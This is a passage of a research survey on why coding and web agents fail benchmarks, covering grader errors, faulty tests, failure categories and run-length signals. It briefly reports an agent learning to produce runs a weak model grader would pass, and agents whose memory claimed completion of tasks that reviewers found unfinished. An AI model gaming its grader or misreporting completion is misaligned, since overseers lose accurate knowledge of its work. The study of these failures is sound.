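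Later results give reason to doubt Mehtiyev and Assunção's suggestion that larger models or more training on code may not overcome this problem. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard, so it must have solved at least 40 of the 55 tasks that all 19 agents had failed. Some of those successes may be due to contamination, and the 15 failures could include the twelve small tasks.

Some of the twelve may also have faulty tests. The agents' fixes passed the agents' own checks but failed the benchmark's tests. Mehtiyev and Assunção say this is because the benchmark's tests check the behaviour at the level of the cause. But they judged the fixes by comparing them with the reference patches, and that comparison can't show whether the tests would also reject a valid fix at another level.

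If these twelve tasks are faulty as often as the hard ones OpenAI audited (59.4%), about seven of them have faults, though this estimate is based only on the audited tasks.

One of the twelve, on a Django task, looks especially doubtful. Mehtiyev and Assunção summarize the difference between the agent's patch and the reference patch as "Issue's fix → Redesign", which suggests that the agent made the change proposed in the bug report while the developer solved the problem another way. If the tests accept only the developer's solution, the agent failed because it followed the bug report's proposal.

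Mehtiyev and Assunção also compared the twelve tasks with 25 that had similarly small patches and that every agent solved. In the unsolved tasks, the fix had to make an average of 2.4 failing tests pass, compared with 1.2 in the solved ones. This difference fits either explanation, since a bug with a deeper cause may affect more behaviour, or the tests may check behaviour that the bug report never mentioned.

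An agent is more likely to be at fault for failing a task's tests when another agent has passed them. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a Django bug in which fields with a fixed list of choices returned values of an unexpected type. The agent Prometheus passed the tests by changing how the choices turn into text and how number fields convert them. SWE-agent reproduced the bug but tried to change how Django builds the lists of choices, while OpenHands tried to change the database queries and the validation of fields. Since the tests accepted Prometheus's solution, the other two agents more likely failed because of where they made their changes.

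### Correct fixes in other places

An agent's patch can differ substantially from the reference patch and still fix the bug. In another case that Majgaonkar and colleagues studied, the algebra library SymPy gave a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. The developer corrected a function that converts fractions into polynomials. SWE-agent instead added a check during the division that compares the simplified expression with the original, and its patch passed the tests.

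Majgaonkar and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the final patches of three agents with the reference patches. The table shows the range across the agents on SWE-bench Verified.

| The agent's patch changes | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| All files in the reference patch | 92–96% | 59–67% |
| All functions in the reference patch | 28–32% | 14–16% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 72% to 81% of failed runs reaching the right files, but it comes from SWE-bench Lite, an older set of 300 tasks.

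Few successful patches miss a file that the reference patch changes, so missing one is a fairly good sign that something has gone wrong. Missing a function that the reference patch changes is a much weaker sign, because about 70% of the successful patches missed at least one. A failed patch that changes different functions from the reference may therefore have failed for some other reason.

Kim and colleagues found much closer agreement between fixes. In 93.7% of the 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the successful models edited exactly the same functions. Only 8.6% of successful runs had an editing recall below 0.8. They conclude that most of these bugs have a standard place for the fix, which would make the reference patch a good guide.

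The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Majgaonkar and colleagues' stricter rule, that a patch must change every reference function, doesn't explain the gap. The average reference patch changes about two functions, so an agent that missed one would typically have a recall of 0.5 and fall below Kim and colleagues' threshold too. Kim and colleagues also counted edits that didn't survive into the final patch, which may explain a little of the difference. The rest probably comes from differences in how the two programs assign edits to functions. Until someone runs both programs on the same patches, the figures for files are more trustworthy than those for functions.

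Even if successful fixes cluster in the same functions, failed runs may not follow the same pattern. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks might allow more varied fixes, and that they can't measure this on tasks no agent has solved, because there are no successful patches to compare.

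## What web agents get wrong, and how much is grader error

Failures on websites are harder to diagnose than failures in code because there is no reference patch to show where the agent should have gone and what it should have changed. Someone reading the trace can compare it only with the expected answer or the expected final state of the site, and several routes may lead there.

The agent's input is different too. It receives each page as text, a screenshot, or both. The text is usually simplified HTML (the code behind the page) or an accessibility tree, which lists the page's buttons, links and fields and was originally meant for screen readers. The agent acts by clicking, typing and scrolling.

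A failed shell command usually returns an error message, but a failed click may leave the screen unchanged. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenWebRL* that a screenshot may not show whether a click selected a text field, or whether the page was already at its end when the agent tried to scroll. An agent that can't tell may keep repeating the same action. They trained a small web agent in a browser that described the effect of each action in a line of text. When they trained it without these messages, its success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, fell from 65% to 57%.

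The closest web equivalent of localization is reaching the right page. For *WebNavigator*, three annotators labeled each of the 106 forum tasks in WebArena with the page from which an agent could carry it out, and 16 pages covered them all. Most web studies have no such labels and rely on people reading the traces.

### Correcting the scores on WebArena-Lite

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues checked how often WebArena's grader marks a run as failed when the agent completed the task. They ran GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. The model attempted each task once in each of four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written hints about the procedure. After every action, the scaffold had the model judge whether the page had changed as intended and update a written memory of its findings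 and progress.

WebArena's own grader scored the runs first. Reviewers then examined every run it had marked as failed, and changed the result only if they could show that the agent had met the task's requirements. They gave the most weight to the state of the site, then to the screenshots, the record of whether each action had worked, and the final answer. The agent's memory came last and could never override the other evidence.

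The reviewers accepted equivalent answers in a different format, harmless extra text, and lists in any order if the task hadn't specified one. They also accepted changes to a site that the grader had missed. They did not accept half-completed forms, answers that no page supported, or the agent's own claim to have finished. Ambiguous cases went to a second reviewer.

| Setting | Grader's passes | Passes after review | Successes recovered | Gain in score |
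|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 9 | 5.45 points |
| 15 steps, with hints | 49 | 61 | 12 | 7.27 points |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 14 | 8.49 points |
| 25 steps, with hints | 51 | 63 | 12 | 7.27 points |

The reviewers found that 47 of the 468 runs the grader had marked as failures, or roughly 10%, were successes. These errors affected the scores more than the set of failures. In the 25-step setting without hints, the grader marked a quarter of the agent's successes as failures, but nearly nine in ten of the runs it marked as failures were real failures.

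The grading errors were also uneven, which made extra steps look harmful. In the grader's results, the number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 43 when agents were allowed ten more steps without hints, but after the review the difference was only one task.

Because the reviewers looked only at failed runs, their corrections could only raise the score. WebArena's grader can also pass a wrong answer that happens to contain the expected text. *Surfer 2* (2025) counted 176 tasks graded this way and 45 that require an exact match. The true scores may therefore be lower than the corrected ones. Gan and colleagues do not report how often two reviewers agreed.

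One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell the grader's errors from the agent's. Task 35 asks for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. By step four, the agent had found an answer of about three hours and 24 minutes and reported that it was done. It then wrote its final action in an invalid format. It eventually exited correctly, but the system still recorded an execution error.

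Gan and colleagues present this as a case in which the agent browsed successfully but had trouble submitting its answer. A stricter reviewer could reply that such an agent hasn't fully done the task. Nine of the runs that remained failures after the review have "invalid action format" as their main cause, so the same kind of mistake can be counted as a failure in one run and not in another.

Task 149, which asks for a February sales report, is a clearer case. The agent chose the right period and entered the dates but stopped before running the report. Its memory recorded substantial progress, but the reviewers left the result as a failure because there was no finished report.

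### Why the other 102 runs failed

The best setting, with 25 steps and hints, still had 102 failures after the corrections. For each one, the reviewers looked for the first consequential error, which they defined as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the chance of finishing in the remaining steps. They then chose one main cause for each failure.

| Main cause | Runs | Share |
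|---|---|---|
| Scrolls up and down without finding anything new | 32 | 31.4% |
| Runs out of steps before reaching the necessary page | 13 | 12.7% |
| Answers before it has the evidence | 13 | 12.7% |
| Writes an invalid action | 9 | 8.8% |
| Leaves a form or edit incomplete | 8 | 7.8% |
| Repeats exactly the same action | 7 | 6.9% |
| Chooses the wrong item or value | 6 | 5.9% |
| Clicks without effect and doesn't correct it | 4 | 3.9% |
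| Repeats similar searches | 3 | 2.9% |
| Guesses without support | 3 | 2.9% |
| Moves between pages in a loop | 2 | 2.0% |
| Other | 2 | 2.0% |

Four of these causes are forms of repetition, and together they account for 44 runs, or 43% of the failures. These labels describe what the agent did but don't explain why. An agent that keeps scrolling up and down may be looking for information that is on another page, that the simplified page text left out, or that it has already seen without recognizing. A simple program can detect the scrolling, but stopping it wouldn't supply the missing information.

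A lack of feedback probably isn't the whole explanation either. The agent kept scrolling even though the scaffold had the model compare the page before and after each action.

The counts also come from a single run of each task. The two 25-step settings had different outcomes on 34 of the 165 tasks, but the hints produced a net gain of only six successes, which was not statistically significant. Some of these differences were probably due to chance, and a second set of runs would give somewhat different counts.

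A bigger limitation is that this agent did poorly by current standards. Its best corrected score was 38.2%, while the leading result Steel.dev lists for the full benchmark is 71.6%. In *WebXSkill* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a plain agent based on the older GPT-5 solved 59.7% of 154 WebArena tasks. Those tasks came from a cleaned subset, which probably helped, but the gap is too large for grader error alone to explain.

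Since GPT-5.5 is the newer model, the scaffold is the more likely reason for its low score. The memory component is not an obvious cause, because it raised the number of tasks that a small Qwen model solved from 23 to 31. The 25-step limit probably isn't the main problem either, as the plain GPT-5 agent needed only about ten steps on average. The 32 scrolling failures all occurred in this scaffold and may be a poor guide to how GPT-5.5 would fail in a better one.

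### Claimed and verified progress

To measure how far a failed run got, Gan and colleagues divided each task into subgoals that a reviewer could check on the site. Progress after step t is

P(t) = subgoals verified after step t / all subgoals

Suppose the sales-report task has four subgoals: opening the report page, entering the dates, running the report and checking the result. An agent that stopped after entering the dates would have a progress score of 0.5. Progress can fall, for instance if the agent overwrites a correct entry, so the reviewers recorded the highest score each run reached.

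In the 40 failed runs that had used all their steps and could be analysed, the highest verified progress averaged 56.2%. Eight runs reached at least 80% and none reached 100%, so no agent had completed the task and then carried on without noticing. But the average may make the runs look closer to success than they were, because every subgoal normally has the same weight, and opening the right page is often easier than the steps that follow.

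In 18 of the 102 failed runs, the agent's memory recorded the task as at least 80% complete, and in seven of those it recorded 100%. Gan and colleagues contrast these seven with the 40 runs that reached the step limit, none of which had a verified completion. But the seven come from all 102 failures, and an agent that has recorded its task as complete will usually stop, so most of the seven may not be among the 40. All seven were still failures after human review, so an agent's record of completion doesn't prove that it finished the task.

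The agent's estimates of its progress rose fastest at the start, by an average of 23.6 percentage points after the first action and 19.0 after the second. By the sixth action, the gain was only 4.2 points. Gan and colleagues interpret this as quick early navigation followed by checking, recovery and repeated exploration. The pattern is weak evidence for this interpretation, because the estimates are the agent's own and cover only 91 of the 165 tasks. Gains on any measure capped at 100% must also shrink near the cap.

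### Three other sets of failures

Three other studies from 2026 also read failed web traces, and each found a different main problem.

*WebNavigator* (2026) gives the agent a map of each site, which a program builds beforehand by clicking through the site. During a task, the agent describes the page it wants, the software retrieves up to 30 candidates, and a model picks one from their screenshots. The software then takes the agent there. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this agent solved 514 of WebArena's 812 tasks (63.3%).

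The researchers read all 298 failed runs. In 58.7% of them, the agent reached the right page but then made a mistake, such as missing a requirement or giving a wrong answer. The agent failed to select the right page in 12.4% and ran out of steps in 9.1%. The researchers attributed the other 19.8% to ambiguous tasks, wrong stored answers or unexpected behaviour by the site.

This resembles the result for software, where capable agents usually found the right file and then wrote a bad fix. But WebNavigator's map does much of the work of finding pages for the agent. When the researchers emptied the map and reran the 514 tasks the agent had solved, it failed 95 of them. In 37 of those it never found the right page, and in another 39 it reached the page but failed there. The researchers didn't also rerun the tasks with the map, so some of the 95 might have failed on a second attempt even with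 it.

The WebXSkill agent can use a library of short action sequences, such as searching a shop for a product, that a model extracted from earlier runs. With GPT-5, it solved 69.5% of the 154 tasks, leaving about 47 failures, which Wang and colleagues sorted into six categories. In the largest, wrong answer extraction, the agent carried out the steps correctly but reported the wrong result.

Some faults did little harm. On the shop's administration site, only 52% of the action sequences ran without an error. The most common error came at the end of a sequence, when it clicked on an inactive part of the page to close a menu. The earlier steps had worked, and the agent still completed 80% of the affected tasks.

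In the OpenWebRL study, lack of access was the main reason a small agent failed on live websites. Yang and colleagues read 100 failed runs by versions of their agent on Online-Mind2Web. In 51, a page didn't load, the site blocked the agent, or a CAPTCHA stopped it. Another 27 failed because of poor reasoning or missing knowledge, typically when the agent met most of a shopper's requirements but overlooked one. In 13, the agent misread the page or clicked the wrong element. The remaining nine involved an unclear task or a mistake by the grader.

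| Study | Model and sites | Failed runs examined | Largest group | Failures due to the task, grader or site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | GPT-5.5, self-hosted | 114, before corrections | Scrolling up and down | 11% |
| *WebNavigator* | Gemini 2.5 Pro, self-hosted | 298 | Errors after reaching the right page | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5, self-hosted | About 47 | Wrong final answer | No separate figure |
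| Yang and colleagues | Small trained model, live | 100 | Blocked access and site problems | 60% |

The type of site explains the most obvious difference, since WebArena's self-hosted sites don't block bots. Without the 51 access and site problems in the last study, 55% of its failures came from reasoning or knowledge, 27% from misreading or misusing the page, and 18% from the task or grader. These proportions are much closer to WebNavigator's.

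The 51% also depends on how the researchers ran the test. For their official scores, they used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, but they sampled the failures from runs without it.

Agents can learn to recover from some website failures. In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues simulated common failures on three benchmarks, including WebArena, and agents' success rates dropped significantly. They then trained a small Qwen model on examples of recovery from such failures, which raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms. When an agent fails a task because a page didn't load, the cause may therefore be the agent's lack of recovery skill as well as the fault in the environment.

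Scaffolds also determine which failures are possible. WebNavigator's agent has six actions, none of which is scrolling, so it could not have produced the largest category of failures in Gan and colleagues' audit.

The remaining differences are hard to interpret because the two papers define their categories differently. If an agent scrolls up and down the right page until it runs out of steps, Gan and colleagues would probably label the failure as scrolling, while the WebNavigator paper would probably label it as reaching the step limit. The papers also treat badly formatted answers differently, which matters even more for estimates of grader error. The WebNavigator paper counts an incorrect output format as the agent's failure. Gan and colleagues would count some of the same runs as successes, so by their rules WebNavigator's 19.8% might be too low.

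*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most recent breakdown of web agent failures. GPT-6.1 Terra completed 94% of 200 tasks on local imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps when it had explicit written instructions. Across Terra and three weaker models, 90.2% of failures on these tasks came from not matching the request to the right product, video or place.

This again partly reflects the tasks, which mostly involve finding an item and adding it to a cart or saved list. Terra had only about 12 of the roughly 130 failures, so the figure mainly describes the weaker models. Another model assigned most of the labels.

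### Models as graders

WebArena's grader mostly follows fixed rules. Live sites change too often for stored answers to stay correct, so researchers commonly use an LLM judge instead.

AgentRewardBench, published in 2025, tests rule-based and model graders on 1,302 traces from five web benchmarks. Gan and colleagues cite its finding that rule-based graders can undercount successes, which agrees with their own audit. Yang and colleagues compared several model graders on the same traces. Precision is the share of a grader's passes that were real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the grader passed.

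| Model grader | Precision | Recall | Precision on WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 80.3% | 69.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4% | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o with the WebJudge method | 73.7% | 71.2% | 72.6% |
| WebJudge-7B | 75.7% | 58.0% | 77.5% |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | 72.8% | 72.5% | 73.5% |

These graders made mistakes in both directions, which can cancel out in the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, and the grader has a precision of 70% and a recall of 80%. The grader will pass 24 of the successes and about ten failures, so the agent will score 34%, close to the true 30%. But anyone who studies the 66 runs marked as failures will read six successes and miss about ten of the 70 real failures.

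Newer models may well be better graders than those in the table. OpenWebRL-Judge-8B, which Yang and colleagues trained, was also at a disadvantage because the traces came from a different kind of agent and lacked the text messages the judge normally receives. In another test, its verdicts matched GPT-4.1's on 89.8% of 500 runs, but this is limited evidence of accuracy because the judge was trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts.

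The choice of grader can change a score considerably. Wang and colleagues had three models grade their agents on Online-Mind2Web. One agent, which could take up to three actions per step, scored 57.3% with GPT-5.1 as the grader and 68.7% with WebJudge. All three graders still gave the highest score to the version of WebXSkill that ran its action sequences automatically.

A model grader also needs to see more than the final answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find the five-star dentist nearest to zip code 98011. It searched without changing the website's location, which was set to Quincy, Washington, then filtered the results by rating and reported a dentist 0.2 miles away. The answer sounded right and every action worked, but the grader failed the run because the screenshots showed that the distance was from Quincy, not 98011.

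Weak graders can do more damage in training, because the agent learns from their grades. When Yang and colleagues used an untrained Qwen model as the grader, their agent received higher rewards during training but succeeded less often in the evaluation. It had apparently learned to produce runs that this grader would pass.

### Repaired versions of WebArena

Researchers have been correcting WebArena's grader since at least 2024. *AgentOccam* (2024) lists tasks in which the grader failed an agent for giving a fuller answer than the stored one. In other tasks, the stored answer contained a typo and the grader required an exact match, so an agent that spelled the word correctly would fail. The researchers modified the grader and reran two competing agents with it so that their own agent would not have an unfair advantage.

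*WebChoreArena* (2025) examined the 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed, out of 684 tasks outside the map site. About 134 of the 229 (58.5%) were faulty, 75 because of errors in the task or its stored answer and 59 because of grading problems. The share is almost the same as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified (59.4%), which also covered only hard tasks.

The 58.5% is consistent with Gan and colleagues' audit, in which about 10% of the failed runs were really successes. An agent can fail a faulty task through its own mistake, and tasks that three agents all fail are more likely to be faulty than tasks that one weak agent fails.

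The Surfer 2 researchers reviewed the benchmark by hand and corrected 71 tasks. They also replaced the text comparisons with a method that accepts harmless differences in wording but is stricter about answers that merely contain the right text. Each repair makes scores harder to compare, because two agents may have been tested on different versions of the same task.

*WebArena Verified* offers a common version of WebArena, with a precise format for each answer. ServiceNow, the software company that maintains it, gives the example of task 10, whose answer is a list of airports. The instructions now name the three fields the agent must fill in for each airport: name, state and zip code. The agent no longer has to guess how to write the list, and the grader can compare each field separately.

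The new grader can also score saved runs without access to the websites, so researchers can apply the old and new rules to the same runs and measure how much of a change in score comes from the grader. Other researchers have started to use the repaired version. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) chose it for its audited tasks and more reproducible scoring.

Better grading rules don't stop one WebArena run from leaving changes on a site that affect the next, a problem *Surfer 2* describes. Gan and colleagues reset the sites before each evaluation and still found at least one task that an earlier run may have affected. *WebArena-Pro* avoids this by running every task in isolation.

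Benchmarks on live sites need continual repair because the sites change. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited one such benchmark, WebVoyager, and found persistent weaknesses in how researchers evaluate web agents. Yang and colleagues used a version with 595 of its 643 tasks, after other researchers had removed tasks that were no longer possible and updated outdated ones. Wang and colleagues dropped four of its 15 websites because site changes or CAPTCHAs had made their tasks invalid. Scores on the same benchmark from different years may therefore come from different tasks.

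## Whether the length or shape of a run predicts failure

Reference patches, expert reviewers and model graders are all expensive or unreliable ways to judge a run, but counting its steps is easy. If failed runs differed from successful ones in length or in the order of their steps, a developer could stop a run early when it was likely to fail, or choose the best of several attempts without knowing the right answer.

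### Longer failures

Two studies from 2025 reported that failed runs are longer. Majgaonkar and colleagues compared three agents, counting each thought, action and result as a separate step. These are their averages for SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | Steps in successful runs | Steps in failed runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 54 | 99 | 82.5% |
| Prometheus | 147 | 221 | 50.7% |
| SWE-agent | 152 | 180 | 18.5% |

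The length of failed runs also varied more, especially for OpenHands and Prometheus. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that working in many small steps, as SWE-agent does, makes wrong steps less damaging. But each agent used a different model, and *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites this study as a comparison that can't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) examined 40 runs by each of three agents, counting a thought, its action and the result as one iteration. RepairAgent averaged 22 iterations when it succeeded and 40 when it failed. The gap was smaller for OpenHands, and AutoCodeRover's successes and failures had similar average lengths.

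These differences probably come from how each agent stops. RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40 iterations, so nearly all its failed runs must have reached the limit. If an agent stops early only when it succeeds, its failed runs will be longer than its successful ones. AutoCodeRover follows a short routine of searching, locating and patching, and it stops after the patch without running tests. It averaged six iterations.

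Newer agents can also have longer runs when they fail. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max's successful runs had a median of 58 turns, and its failed runs had a median of 85. The kinds of software with the lowest pass rates also had the longest runs, which suggests that the difficulty of the tasks may cause both the longer runs and the failures.

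Some agents fail quickly, however. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific code, failed attempts averaged 48.5 minutes for a Qwen model and 7.7 minutes for Haiku. Haiku never ran out of time, but three quarters of its attempts ended no better than the starting point.

### Comparing different agents on the same task

Mehtiyev and Assunção tested whether task difficulty could explain the longer failures. Each of their 19 agents had attempted nearly all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once. Every agent's failures were longer than its own successes, by 14% to 112% depending on the agent. Every agent also tended to take more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved.

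They then compared runs of the same task by different agents, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. The result reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

Two invented agents show how both results can be true. Each attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times:

| Agent | Task | Steps in every run | Runs solved |
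|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Easy | 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Careful | Hard | 60 | 6 of 10 |
| Hasty | Easy | 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Hasty | Hard | 40 | 1 of 10 |

The careful agent has nine successes of 30 steps and six of 60, so its successes average (9 × 30 + 6 × 60) / 15 = 42 steps. The other averages follow in the same way:

| Runs compared | Average success | Average failure |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, both tasks | 42.0 steps | 54.0 steps |
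| Hasty agent, both tasks | 22.9 steps | 33.8 steps |
| Easy task, both agents | 26.0 steps | 22.0 steps |
| Hard task, both agents | 57.1 steps | 46.2 steps |

Each agent's failures are longer than its successes because most of the failures come from the hard task. On each task, the successes are longer than the failures because most of the successes come from the careful agent. But when either agent repeats a task, all its runs of that task have the same length, so length can't predict which of them will succeed.

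Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge a weakness in their second comparison too. It holds the task fixed but not the agent, and the agents that solve a given task are on average better than those that fail. The gap between 44.0 and 39.6 steps therefore doesn't show that an agent would do better by working longer. To separate the effect of run length from that of the agent's ability, researchers need repeated runs of the same task by the same agent.

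### Repeated runs by one agent

Repeated runs are informative because an agent's results often change from one attempt to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. In *ScienceIDE*, 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts.

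In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in OpenHands four times on each of the 500 tasks, then ranked each model's four runs of a task by the number of tokens used. The success rate rose modestly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest and then levelled off, although the run with the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run with the fewest. In the runs that used more tokens, agents more often viewed or edited the same files again, so some of the extra tokens went to repetition.

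Token use is only a rough measure of the number of steps, but longer runs generally use more tokens because OpenHands resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. The relationship between token use and success may also be stronger on some tasks than on average. If a model solves a task in all four runs or in none, those runs can't show any link between the two.

*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) tests whether step counts can identify successful runs. Three models each attempted every SWE-bench Verified task 16 times, and a program picked one of the 16 patches without running the tests. Picking by step count did not help. A method that compared which parts of the model were active during each run raised the success rate by about five points, so better patches were available.

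A long run is therefore a sign that the task is hard for that agent, but only weak evidence that this attempt will fail. A developer who stops every long run will save money mainly by giving up on hard tasks, including some that the agent would have solved.

Runs of similar length can differ in what the agent did. *SkillFlow* (2026) describes four runs of one SWE-bench task. Two succeeded, in 14 and 16 steps, and two failed, in 16 and 17. In both successful runs the agent edited the code and recovered from any error in its edits, while in the failed runs it kept searching and viewing files and never made a successful edit.

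### Reading, editing and checking

Mehtiyev and Assunção also studied the kinds of steps agents took. They combined each action with the environment's response, so a clean edit and an edit with a syntax error counted as different events. Two models in SWE-agent attempted a Django task that needed a one-line fix, one taking 37 actions and the other 36. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

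Across the 19 agents, three habits went with the share of tasks that an agent solved:

| Habit | Correlation with tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Makes its first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spends more of its first ten steps editing | -0.78 |
| Spends more of the whole run checking its work | +0.50 |

The main exception is the Trae scaffold with the Doubao model, which solved 78.5% of the tasks though only 0.1% of its steps were checks. Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 79.2%, and 39.3% of its steps were checks. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that some strong models write correct patches without needing to test them. Trae may also have run checks that are missing from its published traces.

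Each correlation is based on only 19 data points, and the true correlation for checking could be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.8. The agents also range from Claude 3 Opus, which solved 15% of the tasks, to Claude Opus 4.5. Better models may both read more before editing and write better fixes, so the figures don't show that making a weak agent wait before editing would help it solve more tasks.

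These habits also do not show which of an agent's runs will fail. In the six agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined more closely, the habits hardly changed with the size of the reference patch. Claude 3 Opus began editing at once on both small and large tasks, while OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 waited until about the tenth step. Mehtiyev and Assunção propose a monitor that flags runs in which the agent edits too early, but if an agent starts every run the same way, the monitor will flag all of its runs or none.

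### Describing a run as a graph

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Graphectory, a more detailed description that represents a trace as a graph. The graph can be built after the run or during it, when a program can use it to warn the agent.

Each distinct action, such as opening a particular file, is a point in the graph. Arrows connect the actions in the order the agent took them. If the agent repeats an action, the arrow leads back to its existing point and forms a loop. A second set of arrows connects folders to the files inside them, and files to the sections the agent viewed. These show whether the agent narrowed its search steadily or kept backing out of wrong folders.

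The program also assigns actions to three phases: localization (L), patching (P) and validation (V). Some assignments depend on timing. A test run before the first edit counts as localization, because it helps to find the bug, and one run after an edit counts as validation.

A run can be summarized by listing its phases in order. On one Django task, SWE-agent with the model Devstral produced L5P5LPV, meaning five localization steps (L), five patching steps (P), one more of each, and a check (V). With DeepSeek-V3 it produced L6P, which has no check. Both runs passed, although the second skipped the tests that SWE-agent's instructions tell the agent to run after its edit.

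Liu and colleagues applied the method to 4,000 runs by four models in SWE-agent and OpenHands. Failed runs generally had larger graphs with more loops. In an extreme case, SWE-agent with Devstral tried to replace text in the same file 183 times before it reached its cost limit.

Most of these measures were similar in successful and failed runs for Claude Sonnet 4, which explored widely and tested repeatedly even when it succeeded. On medium-difficulty tasks in SWE-agent, its most typical pattern was L6PVLV in successful runs and L7PVLV in failed ones. For the other models, task difficulty may again explain part of the difference between successes and failures, because harder tasks also produced larger graphs and each agent attempted each task only once.

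A loop can be good programming practice, as when an agent reruns a test after an edit. When Liu and colleagues checked suspicious patterns by hand, they found inefficiencies in how agents searched and edited, but none in how agents validated their work.

The size of a graph also depends heavily on the agent. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which presents a tool for displaying the graphs, gives average sizes from about 13 points for SWE-agent with DeepSeek-R1 to 73 for OpenHands with Devstral. Small graphs don't always indicate efficient work, since many DeepSeek-R1 runs ended early when the model replied in the wrong format. A single size cut-off for predicting failure across all agents would therefore mostly separate runs by agent.

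### Whether the signals carry over to other scaffolds

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, tested how well such signals transfer. They analysed 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified by 126 agents, each combining a model with one of 43 scaffolds. For each agent, they measured whether successful runs tended to have higher or lower values of a signal than failed ones. The table shows how many of the 119 agents with enough data had higher values in successful runs and how many had lower values. It leaves out agents with no measurable difference.

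| Signal | Lower in successful runs | Higher in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 111 | 4 |
| Return to earlier patterns of action | 113 | 3 |
| Share of turns with an error | 47 | 48 |
| Share of actions spent exploring | 61 | 44 |
| Share of actions spent editing | 60 | 42 |
| Share of actions spent testing | 29 | 55 |

The link between longer runs and failure appears almost universal, but it comes from comparing each agent's successes and failures across different tasks, so task difficulty distorts it. The link is also modest. If we picked one successful and one failed run by the same agent at random, the successful run would be shorter about 66% of the time, on average.

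Errors were associated with failure for half of the agents and with success for the other half. Ma and colleagues suggest that errors mean different things in different scaffolds. In a scaffold that encourages long exploration, a series of errors may show that the agent is stuck, but errors are normal in one built around quick cycles of editing and testing.

Random sampling does not account for about 69% of the variation between agents, so some of the opposite results are probably real. This supports the explanation better than the even split, which is not enough on its own because a signal unrelated to success would also split evenly by chance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty could still explain the opposite results, since each agent solved a different set of tasks.

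Two common rules for good debugging had average effects close to zero. Running a test after an edit was associated with success for 50 agents and with failure for 33. Exploring before the first edit was associated with success for 26 agents and with failure for 12.

This doesn't contradict Mehtiyev and Assunção's correlations, which compare different agents rather than runs of the same agent. Agents that usually read before editing solve more tasks than agents that don't, but a given agent was hardly more successful in the runs where it explored first than in its other runs. Ma and colleagues could test that rule on only 40 agents, because many others explored first in almost every run.

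The strength of the link between length and success also varied. Ma and colleagues found that the scaffold explained 64% of this variation and the model family 10%. The real gap is probably smaller, because there were so many scaffolds that even randomly assigned scaffold names explained 33% on average. Most scaffolds were also used with only one model family, so the two influences are hard to separate.

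Claude Sonnet 4 was run in eight scaffolds, which allows a cleaner comparison. On a typical measure of its behaviour, the choice of scaffold accounted for 78% of the variation between runs. Yet when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared pairs of agents that used this model in different scaffolds, both agents had the same outcome on 85% to 88% of tasks. A scaffold can therefore greatly change what a run looks like with little effect on whether it succeeds. A developer needs to know what is normal for a scaffold before treating a pattern as a warning.

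### Predicting success from the content of the steps

What an agent did may be more informative than how many steps it took or how it arranged them. For *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected 50 runs for each model-task pair in customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. They kept only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They converted the text of each action and result into numbers that represent its meaning, and trained simple classifiers on about 33 runs of each task.

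On the remaining runs of the same task, the best classifier for each benchmark and model scored the successful run higher than the failed one in 77% to 95% of pairs. The early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested in this way did barely better than chance, but they used only the opening turns. Using the order of neighbouring steps clearly helped in only one of the nine combinations of benchmark and model.

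The outcomes of software tasks may be harder to predict this way. In customer service, the agent's actions include the changes to an order that the grader will check, so a classifier given those actions already has much of the information that determines the grade. The text of a code edit rarely shows so plainly whether hidden tests will pass. The method also needs labelled successes and failures from the same task, which a developer facing a new bug doesn't have.

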